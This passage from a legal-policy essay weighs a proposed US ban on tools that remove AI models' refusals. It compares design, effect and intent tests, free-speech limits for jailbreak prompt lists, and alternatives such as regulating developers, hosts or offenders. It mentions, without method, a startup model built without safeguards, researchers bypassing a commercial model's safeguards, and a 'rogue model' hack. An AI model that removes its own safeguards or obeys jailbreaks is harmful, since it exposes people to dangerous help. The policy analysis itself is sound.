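The draft does not cover the altered model because a person who downloads one needs no tool to remove its safeguards. Such models are already available. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes a Palo Alto startup that promises AI that "doesn't say no". The startup based its latest model on GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and left out many of the usual safeguards.

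Congress could also ban supplying any model that has lost a protected safeguard. The law would then treat equally dangerous models differently. A developer could lawfully release a model that had never refused any request, while supplying a model with the same abilities would be illegal if its refusals had been removed. Congress could avoid this by regulating what a released model will help with, but that would be a rule for developers rather than a ban on removing safeguards.

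### The hard cases under an effect test and an intent test

Congress could replace the design and marketing tests with the Clean Air Act's approach. This would ban any tool with "a principal effect" of defeating a protected safeguard, if the supplier knew or should have known that people used it that way. Alternatively, Congress could require proof that the supplier intended somebody to use the tool to get help with a listed harm.

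| Example | Principal effect test | Intent test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-stripping program | Banned | Lawful unless the author reveals a harmful aim |
| General library | Banned if enough users remove refusals | Lawful |
| Testing suite | Banned without the research exception | Lawful |
| Prompt list | Could be banned without the exception for text | Depends on the author's aim |
| Altered model | Probably outside the ban | Outside the ban, whatever the supplier's aim |

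The stripping program is an easy case under the effect test, but the test works badly for the library because the library's legality would depend on what other people do with it, as EZ Lynk's did.

The intent test protects the library and the testing suite. It also protects a programmer who posts the stripping program under a false name with a note that it is for research only. Congress could let courts infer intent from circumstances. The US Senate bill lets officials do this for copying by considering the volume and timing of requests and whether several accounts acted together. A person who uploads a file once leaves much less evidence. If it were enough to believe that misuse was "likely", as it is in Britain, the ban would cover this programmer, but it would also threaten the library's maintainers and many researchers.

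An intent test also needs careful wording. A federal law on drug equipment covered items "primarily intended" for use with drugs. In *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States*, the US Supreme Court held that the phrase set an objective standard and did not require proof of the defendant's own intent. A drafter who wanted to require that proof would have to say so more explicitly.

Of the three approaches, the design test handles these examples best because it distinguishes the stripping program from the library without requiring evidence of how people use them or what their developers intended.

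### Is the wording too vague?

Opponents could argue that toolmakers would not know what the ban covers. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). The Flipside, a shop in Illinois, sold records, jewellery, novelties and smoking accessories. In 1978 the village began to require a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", and the shop sued before the village had enforced the rule against it.

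An appeals court had struck the rule down because of doubtful cases, such as a paper clip sold beside a copy of *Rolling Stone*. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a law that does not reach constitutionally protected conduct can be struck down entirely for vagueness only if it is vague in all its applications. The rule clearly covered some of the shop's goods. An item was "designed" for drugs if its manufacturer gave it features that led people to use it principally with drugs. The shop sold roach clips, which hold the end of a cannabis cigarette, and the police chief had never seen anyone use one for anything else. The marketing test was even clearer, because it would be hard for a shop to market something for a use without intending that use. The Flipside had displayed a book called *The Pleasures of Cocaine* close to its pipes.

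The refusal-stripping program is much like a roach clip, so the draft's design test has good support. The Court also tolerated more uncertainty in laws that carry civil penalties, require knowledge, or let businesses ask officials what a rule means. The draft has the first two features, and Congress could add the third by having an agency answer toolmakers' questions before they release a product.

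The comparison is weaker in other respects. Illinois law defined the illegal drugs, but it is often unclear when an explanation of how a virus spreads becomes help with a weapon. The Court said a stricter test should apply if a law interferes with free speech, as a ban on publishing code arguably does. The village's own officials were also confused about which items the rule covered, and the Court left any resulting problems to later cases. The draft would therefore probably survive a challenge to the whole text, but a researcher could still win a challenge to how the government applied it.

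### Prompts as speech

*Corley* upheld a ban on code because of the code's function. That reasoning is harder to apply to a jailbreak prompt that people can read as ordinary text. A newspaper might print one to prove that a chatbot is unsafe. In the Flipside case, the village regulated pipes displayed near books about drugs, but not the books. A published list of prompts is more like the books, which is a good reason for the ban not to cover it.

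Exempting lists of jailbreaks seriously weakens the ban, because it leaves out one of the easiest ways around a hosted model's safeguards. The draft would still cover programs that generate jailbreaks automatically, unless a research exception applied. A court would find it easier to treat these programs like DeCSS.

The marketing test raises a different free-speech question. The US Supreme Court has said that governments may ban speech that proposes an illegal transaction. That justifies banning an advertisement for a tool to make ransomware. It is a less convincing reason to ban an advertisement that promises only a model without refusals, because removing refusals at home is usually legal, and if the tool was designed for something else, only the advertisement makes the sale illegal.

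### Critics, competitors and suppliers abroad

Developers might try to use a ban against people who embarrass or compete with them. The draft limits this by denying developers the right to sue and by leaving their other rules unprotected. A developer could still complain to an attorney general, or send a letter citing the law and hope the recipient gives in, as Felten's team did at first in 2001. Congress could discourage baseless threats by letting recipients recover their legal costs from the sender.

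A similar dispute has arisen over the US House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which also targets foreign copying of closed models. The bill counts some breaches of a company's terms of use as attacks. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but objects that companies change these terms frequently and often forbid conduct that poses little security risk. Maldonado wants the bill to target deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying, and to explicitly protect academic research and security testing. The objection applies equally to a tool ban, so the draft ban protects technical measures, not contract terms.

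Suppliers abroad are harder to deal with. The US Senate bill relies on sanctions against foreign companies that copy American models or sell fraudulent accounts for that purpose. Officials would identify these companies, restrict trade with them and block their property in the United States. Similar sanctions could hurt a jailbreak service that needs card payments or American servers, but they would barely affect a volunteer abroad who gives a program away.

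### The case for a narrow ban

A ban makes most sense against businesses that sell to people who could not defeat a safeguard themselves. Gray Swan's competition suggests that most people lack the skill. One skilled seller can supply thousands of customers, and stopping that seller is quicker than finding each customer after an attack. Shutting down a seller also gives the provider of a hosted model time to fix the model.

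Under the ban, the government could act before anyone was hurt, without having to prove what each customer did. Computer intrusion law already covers many services that use stolen accounts. The ban would add the most to existing law for sellers who help customers misuse their own lawful accounts, and for apps that let people without technical skills remove a model's refusals.

The case for a ban is even stronger when a tool serves a single harm and has few legitimate uses. In April 2026, for example, the Minnesota House passed a bill to ban the technology for making fake nude images of people without their consent, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Such a ban does not need to protect every developer's safeguards or define a jailbreak.

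### Regulating developers, hosts or harmful acts instead

The main argument for regulating developers is that they can repair a safeguard, while a court order against a toolmaker leaves the weakness in place. Anthropic's dispute with the government in June 2026 shows how much pressure officials can apply. After Amazon researchers found a way around some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model on 12 June. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it could not check everyone's nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

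This way of getting a repair also had serious drawbacks. Anthropic reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that the new filter blocked harmless coding requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners. A law with clear standards would be better than sudden orders, but even these orders produced a repair, which suing the Amazon researchers would not have done.

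Congress is considering several rules for AI developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The House's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or restrict dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

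A shutdown order would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so rules for those models have to take effect before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic that governments should require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, on the grounds that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from limits on open-weight competitors, but that does not weaken the point about timing. A test before release can show that a model is dangerous without its refusals, while a tool ban applies only after release.

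A law could also target hosts, particularly those of altered models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that controls on distribution have limited effect when anyone can copy a file. It proposes making commercial distributors, cloud companies, hosting platforms and retraining services liable for foreseeable harms from defective or missing safeguards. This would cover products like the Palo Alto startup's, which the draft misses. But Congress would first have to deal with section 230, and hosts that fear liability may delete lawful research along with dangerous models. That risk would be lower if hosts instead had a duty to remove specific models after notice from a public authority.

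Lawmakers could also keep the tools legal and punish what people do with them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds the law straightforward when a user deliberately commits a crime with a jailbroken model, because the user has both acted and intended the crime. Researchers and library maintainers could keep working, and lawmakers would not have to define a safeguard. This approach works best where police can identify offenders and the threat of prison deters them. It works much less well against a biological attack, because prosecution comes after people have died.
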